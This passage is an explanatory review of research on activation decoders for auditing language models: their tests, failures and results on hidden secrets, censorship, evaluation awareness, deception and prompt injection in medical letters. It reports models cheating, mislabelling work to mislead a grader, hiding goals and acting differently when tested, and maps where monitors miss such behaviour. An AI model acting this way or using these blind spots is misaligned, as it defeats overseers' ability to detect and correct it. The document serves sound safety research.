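Jakkli and colleagues ran into the same problem in a more realistic setting. They had shown earlier that some Chinese models, including Qwen3-32B, know facts about politically sensitive subjects but lie about them or refuse to discuss them. To test whether an oracle could reveal this, they gave Qwen prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and the detention of Uyghurs, and asked the oracle whether the model was hiding information.

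The oracle always distinguished the sensitive topics from banal ones, which sounds promising. But it is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it already knows which subjects Qwen censors. The researchers repeated the questions without activations, and also put them to an ordinary copy of Qwen with the transcript. These are the numbers of answers, out of three, that detected censorship:

| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen with the transcript |
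|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tiananmen Square | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Uyghurs | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The oracle detected censorship in five of nine answers when given activations and in seven of nine without them. Nine answers are too few to show that activations make the oracle worse, but there is no sign that they help. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that training the oracle to answer questions about hidden instructions and model behaviour also weakened its own censorship. If so, the oracle could state facts that Qwen withholds, without reading them from Qwen's activations.

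An auditor who saw only the first column would probably conclude that the oracle had uncovered some of what Qwen was hiding. The auditor would be right that Qwen was hiding something, but the oracle's answers would not be evidence for it.

### The human parallel: source monitoring

People make a similar mistake when they remember something correctly but are wrong about where it came from. The psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues use the term source monitoring for working out a memory's origin. On their account, memories aren't reliably labeled with their source, so people infer it from clues such as the amount of sensory detail. Someone can therefore read about an event, picture it vividly and later believe that they saw it.

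A source-monitoring error differs from accepting a related lure because the remembered content may be accurate. If John Dean had read a correct fact in one of his newspaper clippings and later remembered hearing it in the Oval Office, his testimony on that point would have been accurate but would not have corroborated the newspaper. Similarly, a readout that repeats the transcript can't corroborate it.

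Researchers can remove the activation and ask the decoder the same question again. The second answer shows what the decoder would have said from its own knowledge alone.

### Answers that the text can't supply

Some decoders pass these tests. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled PersonaQA data and gave the target only a person's name. Their oracles were trained on the original models, so they had no knowledge of the facts. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent for an untrained decoder to about 14 per cent for the full oracle. The Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle reached 35 per cent.

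The low scores in Li and colleagues' tests may be partly due to how weakly the target had learned the facts. A linear probe they trained on related data averaged only 25 per cent, so the activations may not contain much more information than those scores reflect. Karvonen and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the facts correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

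The models trained to keep a secret word provide stronger evidence. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied an original model's NLA, unchanged, to three copies fine-tuned with different secret words. The NLA gave a different answer for each copy. The user's message and the NLA were the same in all three cases, so neither text inversion nor the NLA's own knowledge can explain the differences.

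Subtraction works on a similar principle. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of its secret-keeping copies, which should remove much of what they have in common. NLAs given the difference recovered the secret word for most copies.

Jakkli and colleagues found evidence that the oracle reports the activations. They added a "pirate" vector to the target's activations that was too weak to change its reply noticeably. A language model reading the reply identified no changes, while the oracle described the target as contemplating "the mysteries of the sea".

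Success of this kind may not carry over to ordinary models. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a narrow task may work much like an added vector, leaving a strong signal that is unusually easy to read. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that activation tools clearly helped auditors investigate narrowly fine-tuned models. But none of the three tools it tested beat a transcript-only baseline at predicting how prompt edits would change a model's behaviour, even after an AI agent spent a night optimising their use.

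A text-only comparison also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen did better with NLA readouts of a few activations than with the document. Given only the document, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen did with either. The readouts therefore contained information that Qwen couldn't report from the text, but a stronger reader could have worked it out from the text alone.

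NLAs may be somewhat less prone than oracles to drawing on their own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question, whereas an NLA receives no question. They also speculate that an NLA is less able to draw new conclusions because it receives only one activation, not the full context, but they acknowledge that it could still infer things the activation doesn't contain.

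### Decoders that start from a flawed model

Researchers usually test an oracle trained on a clean version of the flawed model. An auditor may have no clean version, because a flaw can emerge during pretraining or develop gradually.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested what happens without one. They used two families of small models, one with a preference for Italian food and the other with a fixation on military submarines. Each family had seven models, trained to have the same flaw by different methods. They trained one oracle on an Italian-food model, one on a submarine model and one on an ordinary model. All three oracles then read activations from both families on unrelated prompts, and another language model tried to identify each flaw from the oracles' answers.

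The Italian-food oracle rarely revealed the preference for Italian food, but it revealed the submarine fixation about as well as the ordinary oracle did. The submarine oracle showed the reverse pattern. Each oracle therefore worked in general but failed on the flaw in its own starting model, even when another model had acquired that flaw by a different method. The researchers found a similar effect in secret-keeping models. An oracle trained on one of these models was much worse at recovering that model's secret word than an oracle trained on the original model.

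Their tentative explanation begins by dividing an activation for a text x into two parts:

h(x) = μ + d(x)

Here μ is the model's average activation and d(x) is whatever is specific to the text. The correct answers in the oracle's training depend on d(x) and never on μ, so the oracle learns to ignore μ. A flawed model adds a third part, q(x), for the flaw:

h(x) = μ + q(x) + d(x)

The strength of q(x) may vary from text to text, but it is present throughout the training data and no training answer mentions it, so the oracle learns to ignore it too. An oracle trained on a clean model doesn't learn this, because it never encounters q(x) during training.

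Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the same blind spot with a slightly different design. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained oracles on activations from each. These are the results for copies that gave hints and whose fine-tuning data consisted only of the word game:

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word recovered | Exact word or a close associate |
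|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse all requests for the word, and these models were harder for every oracle to read. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, the leaf oracle still favoured "moon" and the moon oracle favoured "leaf".

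The two studies provide evidence against the explanation that the oracle inherits the model's secrecy. The Italian-food models weren't keeping a secret. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles differed only in which model supplied the training activations, according to their appendix, so the oracles' starting weights had apparently never been trained to hide a word.

Information about the word also seems to reach the oracle. Probes inside the affected oracles could still be used to identify which of the five words was involved, with about 93 per cent accuracy when the target was giving hints. That accuracy may partly reflect differences between the individual models rather than their words, since activations from the same models appeared in both the training and test data. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers removed the effects of oracle training from layers 18 to 23 alone, and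 the probability of the correct word recovered substantially. The affected oracles often gave wrong answers with high confidence, so an auditor couldn't rely on low confidence as a warning.

### An NLA that named its own model's flaw

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got the opposite result with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained it to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Some of its training data described these biases in a fictitious Oxford study. The NLA started from this model and was then trained on general text that didn't mention the study. Its readouts still came to mention reward-model bias, and sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?"

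The training objective may explain part of the conflict. Training does not reward an oracle for mentioning a flaw that none of its training answers depends on, but it can reward an NLA for mentioning anything that helps rebuild the activation. The NLA has this advantage only if the flaw's signal varies, because mentioning a constant signal brings no reward, as with the sentence about Carthage in Zhang and Turner's study.

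The signals in these models do seem to differ in this way. In Bersia and Gaintseva's models, probes identified the secret word with at least 98 per cent accuracy on unrelated prompts such as arithmetic questions, so fine-tuning had left a trace nearly everywhere. In the Haiku model, mentions of reward-model bias were most frequent at the token that opens the model's turn. The general text used to train the NLA may seldom have produced that signal, in which case training would have done little to make the NLA ignore it.

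The decoders also differed in their prior knowledge. The Haiku model was trained on documents that described its flaw, and the NLA inherited that knowledge. The secret-keeping models that Fornasiere and colleagues used were fine-tuned on data that didn't contain their secret word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret their result as NLA training drawing out the flawed model's latent knowledge. But some of that knowledge could come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activation, as in the PersonaQA tests.

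Some evidence suggests that the activation affects the readout. The NLAs that missed the hidden motive at a later layer still mentioned specific biases, and they presumably started with the same knowledge. This fits earlier research that found signs of reward-model bias only at the earlier layer. Swapping the activation would test this more directly. If the same NLA mentioned the Oxford study when reading an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5, which had never encountered the study, the mention would have to come from the NLA's own knowledge.

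The studies also scored readouts differently. An NLA writes several sentences, and the researchers accepted any of a set of related terms, while a secret-word oracle had to produce one particular word. The Haiku model is also probably much larger than the others. With so many differences between the studies, we can't yet say that NLAs are immune to the blind spot. Training an oracle and an NLA on the same flawed model would help settle the question.

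An auditor can start the decoder from an earlier version of the target, but this helps only if that version predates the flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually build NLAs from early snapshots of Claude models and say that these seem to work on related versions, though they haven't studied this carefully. Using an unrelated model as the decoder would avoid a shared flaw, but with current methods such a decoder reads the target's activations poorly. When Li and colleagues trained a decoder based on Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 20 per cent on the six kinds of factual question, compared with 41 to 84 per cent for a decoder based on Llama.

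## Dangerous cognition that a theme-level readout can catch

Even when a readout comes from the activation, its theme (the topic, intent or framing of what the model is representing) is more reliable than its details. An auditor can therefore expect it to reveal a danger that changes the theme. To check whether a danger does, the auditor can summarise the model's state in one sentence for the dangerous case and one for the innocent case. A decoder has a fair chance of telling the cases apart if the summaries differ in theme, but probably little chance if they differ only in a name or a number.

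In the login example, both summaries might be "editing authentication code, security concern". They would differ if the model also represented an intention to hide the edit from a reviewer. Decoders are far from perfect even at this level. On the harmful requests Zhao and colleagues used, question-trained decoders recovered only about half to two thirds of the available score for intent.

It also helps if the theme lasts. Suppose an auditor reads 50 random tokens from a transcript and flags it if any readout mentions the danger. If a share p of all the readouts would mention it, and the mentions are spread evenly, the chance of a flag is:

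P(flag) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

A theme that appears in 10 per cent of readouts will almost certainly cause a flag. One that appears in 2 per cent will cause a flag 64 per cent of the time, and one that appears in 0.1 per cent will do so only 5 per cent of the time. The formula also applies to false mentions, so an NLA that wrongly mentions the danger in 0.1 per cent of readouts would flag 5 per cent of innocent transcripts.

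### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test interprets everything else in the conversation differently, so evaluation awareness should meet the condition well. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude Opus 4.6 will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned suspecting a test. But a readout from the same transcript included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

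Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the situation in three ways that should make a model more or less likely to suspect a test, and checked whether the readouts changed to match. They used the 50-token rule and had a language model grade each readout. The grader counted readouts that referred to a test, such as "This is a safety evaluation context", as awareness, but not those that only described a test-like format, such as "Indian chemistry exam format". Two of the researchers graded 186 readouts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent of them.

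The researchers first compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. Among 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the method flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Such false alarms are to be expected, because a conversation about tests shares a theme with a suspicion of being tested. The researchers took 4 per cent as a rough noise floor and found that the method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The noise floor is uncertain, since two flags in 50 are consistent with a true rate between about 1 and 13 per cent, so a result just above 5 per cent is weak evidence that the model suspected a test.

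The second manipulation was steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs. The researchers subtracted the activations on a matched prompt from those on a prompt stating that the model was being tested, then added or subtracted a small multiple of the resulting vector at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector produced more flags and subtracting it produced fewer. This happened even on two question-and-answer benchmarks where the model never mentioned a test.

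For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rewritten prompts produced no more flags than the originals on any of the 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

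Each result has another possible explanation. Realistic prompts contain different text, as do real conversations, so an NLA that recovered some of the text could infer from it whether the conversation was a test. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged but alters the activations the NLA reads, so the NLA may have been describing the added vector. Neither explanation covers all three results, so they are more convincing together than separately. The researchers claim only that the readouts move in the right direction. A flag rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model is 20 per cent sure it is being tested, and on the blackmail test the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed.

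Anthropic has since reported a more demanding measure in its system cards, which document each model's testing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026), discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

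cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Changing the prompt can settle that, though a readout that mentions a test can't. peralice (2026) tried this in a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. In one task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls the result very tentative, but if it holds up, tests of this kind will understate how often the newer model cheats.

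### Misleading a grader

During the audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, NLAs showed reasoning about how the model's work would be graded. In a training task, the model was instructed not to use macros, which are shorthand names that expand into longer code. It used one anyway, and near the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The readouts referred to a presumed grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it. The model's written output mentioned neither the grader nor any attempt to mislead it.

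A careful reader of the script could find both the macro and the false label. The readouts added a purpose for the label, which could otherwise have been a leftover from an earlier draft. The danger here is in the intent, and the auditor can get the details from the transcript.

This is a single example, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the same kind of reasoning more closely in the random-number experiment with Opus 4.6. The readouts indicated that even numbers would earn a reward and that the situation might be an alignment test. The researchers edited the readouts so that even numbers earned a penalty instead, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the line of code about the reward. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random vector, and it still always answered with a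 number.

This is better evidence than the rabbit-and-mouse experiment, where the edited text contained the word that later appeared in the poem. The edit here reversed the meaning of the incentive without introducing the word "odd" or any particular number, and the model's choice changed accordingly. The readouts had therefore captured something that influenced the answer, at least in a setting that the researchers call a toy.

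### A mistaken belief about the user

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one such conversation, the readouts described the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt's mention of vodka doesn't seem to explain this, because the readouts mentioned Russian before that word and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

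The researchers then searched for language names in the readouts from five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The language of the eventual reply appeared repeatedly, well before the model began writing in it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. So the NLA wasn't just prone to mentioning foreign languages.

The model seemed fixated on the user's "real" language, though very little in the prompt suggested one. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, and they found such data when they looked for it.

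The readouts correctly identified "Russian", which is a fairly specific word. It described the user throughout the conversation, so it worked more as a framing than as a name mentioned once.

### One cause behind many quirks

The version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploits biases in reward models can be used to test a whole audit. Its training data includes a fictitious Oxford study that lists 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and an aversion to suggesting that people see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them.

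Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the audit to an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about this model organism. The agent could question the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data before writing a report. The audit succeeded only if the report went beyond finding biased behaviour, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and showed that the model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon. The report could do this, for instance, by naming the Oxford study or by showing that the model's internals labelled its behaviour as reward-model bias.

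The benefit of the NLA depended on what else the agent had:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Some agents found the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved |
| All of it | Agents won more often |
| Only the pretraining data, which contained the Oxford documents | No benefit |

In a typical successful audit without training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found readouts containing "known reward model biases". Agents with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, so the NLA was little more than a distraction. Agents with all the data did worse than those with only the pretraining data. They seemed to assume the problem arose later in training and mostly searched the data from those stages.

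NLAs did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found. Each quirk is a separate detail, and an agent has to think of a prompt that brings it out. The quirks share a root cause, much as the words on a DRM list share the theme of "sleep", and NLAs work best at the level of shared themes. Sparse autoencoders were stronger on details. They had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and they didn't reliably help agents win.

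Two features of the test may have favoured NLAs. The NLA began as a copy of the flawed model, so some of the knowledge may have come from the NLA itself. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the original undervalued such evidence. They tuned the new rubric until it matched their judgements of 22 reports, and kept it fixed for all the runs.

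### Why decoders can recover a secret word

Readouts can reveal a secret word, even though it seems like the kind of detail that decoders miss. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* found that, across four models fine-tuned to hide a word, NLA readouts included the word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions, although it appeared in only 3 of the 384 transcripts. At positions where the text was identical for every copy of a model, readouts included that copy's own word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 per cent.

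The likely explanation is that the secret word dominates the model's state, whereas a surname in a patient's notes does not. Fine-tuning has taught these models to base every hint on the secret word, so the word has become the topic of the conversation even though nobody says it. At the same token of the same question, the readout from one fine-tuned copy described a quiz about the moon, while the readout from another described a puzzle about ships.

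Several other results fit this explanation. The word was already readable while the model was processing the user's message. For Llama-3.3-70B, readouts contained it at 21 per cent of positions in the user's message and 15 per cent in the reply. Using probes, Bersia and Gaintseva also found traces of the secret word on unrelated prompts, such as arithmetic questions.

Recovery also seems to be harder when the word plays a smaller part in fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on models whose fine-tuning data was 90 per cent ordinary chat, and it named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracle reached 94 per cent on models trained only on the word game. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the proportion of chat may not account for the whole difference.

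A password that appears once in a long transcript has no such influence on the model's state, so a decoder's success with secret words is weak evidence that it could recover the password.

### Subtracting the original model

Fine-tuning may change the full activation only slightly. When an auditor subtracts the original model's activation on the same text, that change can become the main theme of the difference.

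Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried this with 20 secret words in each of four models. In all four, the word was easiest to recover from positions before the user's message, in the system prompt or the formatting around it. The activations there are the same whatever the user asks, so an auditor doesn't need a clever prompt or a reply from the model. The method produced some false positives. "Book", and to a lesser extent "song", appeared in the NLA output for nearly every copy, so finding either word there was poor evidence that it was the secret.

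The researchers also counted words that suggest concealment, such as "secret" and "hint". In most of the models, positions that revealed the secret word seldom revealed the concealment, and vice versa. They suggest that a readout is too short for both, so the stronger concept in the difference crowds out the other. Consistent with this, when they rewarded the Qwen2.5-7B NLA for naming the word, mentions of the right word rose from 9 to 36 per cent on copies it hadn't trained on, but mentions of concealment fell. With Gemma-3-12B, however, both rose. If crowding out is common, an auditor who finds one hidden theme shouldn't assume it is the only one.

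The same study tested three models fine-tuned on harmful advice. An AI agent tried to identify what each model had learned from fine-tuning, and a judge graded its answer from 1 to 5. The comparison included the Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method whose steps include adding the activation difference back into a model and examining the text it then generates. In the last column, the agent could question the original and fine-tuned models but had no access to their activations.

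| Fine-tuning data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Dangerous extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

Karvonen and colleagues, who used the same test, explain that a grade of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning. So with NLAs, the agent usually identified the subject but little else. A typical readout began with the genre, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned financial advice only in passing. The agent took the genre to be the main finding, and its conclusions rarely included the misaligned behaviour. Giving financial advice is harmless in itself, so a readout that conveys the topic but not the recklessness of the advice misses the danger.

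### Lies and injected instructions

Deception should be easier to detect than any particular lie, because an intention to deceive can affect a whole reply. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* tested this with Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying transcripts. For Gemma-3-27B, a judge found signs of deception in the readouts at 3.3 per cent of positions in lying replies and 0.4 per cent in honest ones. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B were 4.5 and 0.6 per cent.

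These differences are large in relative terms, but few readouts suggest deception. If the signs were spread evenly, flagging a Gemma reply whenever at least one of 50 sampled readouts mentioned deception would catch 81 per cent of the lying replies and wrongly flag 18 per cent of the others. The signs probably cluster in some replies, which would lower both figures. For Llama, about 86 per cent of the readouts that suggested deception came from conversations in which the system prompt told the model to lie, and two thirds came from a system message, so an auditor could find most of this by reading the transcript.

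Prompt injection produced a stronger signal. In these attacks, someone hides an instruction in material the model is supposed to process, such as a film review. Readouts from tokens inside the hidden instruction were 13 to 66 times as likely to describe an embedded instruction as readouts from the rest of the same message. They did so most often when the attacker openly told the model to ignore its previous instructions, and less often when the new instruction just followed the review. The attack is in the text either way, so these readouts mainly help to locate it. Readouts from the model's reply can be more useful, because the attacker may have designed the reply to look normal.

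### Manipulated medical answers

In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of attacks on medical tasks in both the model's replies and the activations behind them. They gave Gemma-3-27B hospital discharge letters with a hidden instruction. One attack made the model summarise the letter as good news and leave out the patient's illnesses. The other made it favour the drugs nifedipine and aspirin when recommending treatment for high blood pressure, while appearing neutral.

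One version of each attack disguised the instruction as a hospital style guide in the middle of the letter, and the other used the model's own formatting markers to forge a system instruction. The researchers ran Anthropic's released NLA on every token of each answer. A judge model then looked for signs of manipulation, either in the readouts or in the answer itself. The judge didn't see the letter, so the hidden instruction couldn't hijack it too.

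| Attack | Flagged from the readouts | Flagged from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out illnesses, style guide | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Leave out illnesses, forged system instruction | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Favour two drugs, style guide | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Favour two drugs, forged system instruction | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Without an attack, the judge flagged one set of readouts in 50 for each task. Leaving out illnesses changes the purpose and tone of the whole summary, and the readouts reflected this with phrases such as "affirming positive, reassuring language throughout". But that phrase also describes the visible answer, and the judge had been told to look for reassurance and omission, among other things. The unattacked summaries named real illnesses, so the test doesn't establish how often the judge would flag a truthful summary for a healthy patient.

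A smaller experiment in the same study separates the theme of a request from the model's decision about it. Hauke and colleagues gave the model 20 unsafe medical requests; it refused 14 and complied with 6. While the model was still reading, the readouts showed a safety concern for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused and for none of 20 harmless ones, but they also showed one for the requests it later complied with. Signs of a refusal became reliable only once the model began to answer.

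The drug attack comes closest to a direct test of whether a danger has to change the theme to be caught. With the style guide, the model revealed the attack in 30 of its 50 answers by citing an "institutional prescribing note". Following a hospital directive is a separate theme, and the judge flagged most of these cases from the readouts. With the forged instruction, no answer referred to a directive, and the judge flagged only 7 of 50. The forged format can't fully explain the low rate, because the judge caught the other attack in 45 of 50 cases when it used the same format.

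Medical images with the attack in faint text underneath gave a less clear result. The judge flagged the forged drug instruction from the readouts in 15 of 19 cases, but the model recommended nifedipine in only 9. At least six flags therefore came from cases where the drug attack failed, perhaps because the readouts reflected the instruction itself.

On Llama-3.3-70B, which the researchers tested only with text, the judge flagged the forged drug instruction in 6 of 50 cases, as often as it flagged letters with no attack. It still caught the omission attack in 49 or 50 of 50 cases. On Gemma, the forged instruction had worked in all 50 text cases. Nifedipine appeared in every answer as one ordinary blood-pressure drug among others, so the attack did not change the answer's theme.

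## Telling a true account from a close false one

The forged instruction to favour nifedipine mostly went unnoticed because the model's answers still looked like ordinary advice about high blood pressure. The same problem arises whenever a harmless account of what a model is doing has the same theme as a dangerous one, because a readout of the theme fits both. The auditor can tell them apart only if the readout is right about the detail in which they differ.

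### Details that can carry the danger

At least six kinds of detail can turn a harmless account into a dangerous one. The pairs below are invented examples, and the last column gives the evidence on whether decoders recover the difference.

| Detail | Harmless account | Dangerous account | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does what to whom | The model is warning the user about the scammer | The model is warning the scammer about the user | Tested: some of it survives |
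| Negation | The model plans to report the failed test | The model plans not to report the failed test | Mostly inferred: a few single cases |
| Condition or date | The model will delete the logs after the audit | The model will delete the logs before the audit | Inferred |
| Quantity | The model is recommending a dose of 5 mg | The model is recommending a dose of 50 mg | Tested on patients' ages: mostly lost |
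| Identity of a target | The model is sending the customer file to the company's accountant | The model is sending the customer file to a competitor | Tested on names: mostly lost |
| Speaker's belief | The model writes that the backup worked, and represents this as true | The model writes that the backup worked, and represents this as false | Tested: a weak signal survives |

The evidence that decoders miss details is strongest for the identity of a target, since they almost never recovered the names in Zhao and colleagues' patient notes. The closest test of quantity is the patients' ages in the same notes, which decoders also recovered poorly.

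Decoders keep some information about roles. Readouts helped a judge model distinguish between the similar texts in Lek and colleagues' pairs, such as the one about Alice, Bob and the book, but left a good deal of doubt.

The evidence on negation consists only of single cases that point in different directions. In one, LatentQA reversed the claim in the request about women being inferior to men. In another, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reversed the incentive in a readout, and the model's choice of number changed. The second case shows that an NLA's text can convey a reversal, but not how often the verbalizer gets the direction right.

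The entry for conditions and dates is based only on inference. "Before the audit" and "after the audit" have nearly the same theme. The timing may also affect the model's next-word predictions at only a few tokens, and if so, activations at other tokens may not contain it.

Belief is different because the model's sentence is the same in both accounts, so its wording can't show which one is true. In the Liars' Bench results, few readouts from lying replies suggested deception, though even fewer from honest replies did. An auditor can also ask an oracle directly, as *Telling FIBS* (2026) did with model organisms that deny having a hidden goal. It gave an oracle their activations from every layer and position and asked, "Did the assistant respond truthfully?" The oracle had to answer yes or no, which rules out a vague answer. Even a correct "no" would leave the auditor to work out what the truth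 was.

### One true account and its rivals

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï tested whether a readout helps a reader reject a close false account. The test used 100 real conversations between people and chatbots, and the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each NLA described one activation per conversation, from the end of the assistant's reply.

A separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B read the transcript up to that point and wrote a true account, one or two sentences long, of each of four aspects: the topic, the kind of exchange, the user's actions and the assistant's actions. The same model then edited each account into false rivals, keeping most of the wording. It wrote up to eight rivals with one changed claim and up to eight with two, and the two sets went into separate lineups. In one conversation, the true account described the user as creating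 a "reality-shifting adventure", and a rival changed this to a "time-traveling" one.

The rivals had to read fluently, and the words they introduced could not appear in the transcript. A judge model with access to the transcript also had to choose the true account whichever of the two came first. Denamganaï added this last check because the judge tended to choose the first account it read. When both accounts were true, it chose the same one in both orders only 28 per cent of the time. After all the checks, 96 conversations remained for Qwen and 93 for Gemma.

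The editing prompt specified changes to "a named thing, a topic, an attribute, a stated purpose". The results therefore apply most directly to the identity of a target. They do not separately test reversed roles, negation, dates or quantities.

Each reader in the experiment received a lineup of accounts and some evidence, such as the NLA's readout or the transcript. Its score is the share of rivals that it ranked below the true account, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. However, editing can leave traces, and a reader might spot the original account without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore scored each reader again with evidence from a different conversation, and used the result as a floor:

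gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A gain of 0 means the right evidence didn't help, and a gain of 1 means it raised the reader to a perfect score. For example, an AI judge that read the Qwen NLA's readouts scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, so its gain was 0.052 / 0.437, or 0.12.

That score is easier to interpret as a rate of correct choices. The judge names one account per lineup. If it names a rival, the true account loses to that rival and ties with the other seven, which gives a score of 0.4375. In a full lineup of nine accounts, an average of 0.615 therefore means that the judge chose the true account about 32 per cent of the time. The floor corresponds to 22 per cent, and blind guessing to 11 per cent. (More than half the lineups had fewer than eight rivals, so these figures are approximate.)

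Denamganaï also ran an easier identification test, which kept the same true accounts but replaced the rivals with true accounts of other conversations. A reader can pass it by working out which conversation the readout describes. The lineups with rivals test discrimination, because every account in them is about the right conversation and only one is true.

### Good at identification, poor at discrimination

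These are the gains for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent. In the last column, Denamganaï replaced the true account with a paraphrase, so that a reader couldn't succeed by favouring the original wording.

| Reader | Evidence | Identification | Discrimination | Discrimination, true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | Transcript | 94.7 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Small entailment model | Transcript | 55.9 | 62.9 | – |
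| AI judge | NLA readout | 73.3 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| Small entailment model | NLA readout | 2.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| The NLA's own reconstructor | NLA readout | 58.4 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma's reconstructor | NLA readout | 63.6 | 18.1 | 7.3 |
| The NLA's own reconstructor | Activation | 60.2 | 17.7 | 2.4 |
| Linear probe | Activation | 73.6 | 17.3 | 4.9 |

The entailment model is a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. A reconstructor can act as a reader because it turns any text into a vector. It ranks the accounts by how closely their vectors match the readout's vector or the original activation.

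Apart from the entailment model, the readers that used a readout or an activation gained 58 to 74 per cent on identification. None gained much more than 18 per cent on discrimination. When given the transcript, the AI judge gained 92 to 100 per cent on the same lineups, and even the small entailment model gained 63 per cent. So the differences between the accounts were clear enough in the text the target model had processed.

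Rewording the true account removed most of the reconstructors' and the probe's gains, and what remained was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their earlier success seems to have come from the original wording rather than the account's claims. The AI judge kept its small gain, but with only 96 conversations, Denamganaï could not establish that it was better than the other readers on the reworded accounts.

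Gemma's readouts were more useful. They improved the AI judge's discrimination by 26 per cent, and by 25 per cent after rewording, which is about a quarter of the improvement it got from the transcript.

To test whether the judge scored poorly because it ignored the readouts, Denamganaï added the nonsense word "zorblax" to both the true account and the readout. The judge's score rose to 0.976, so ignoring the readouts doesn't explain its poor results.

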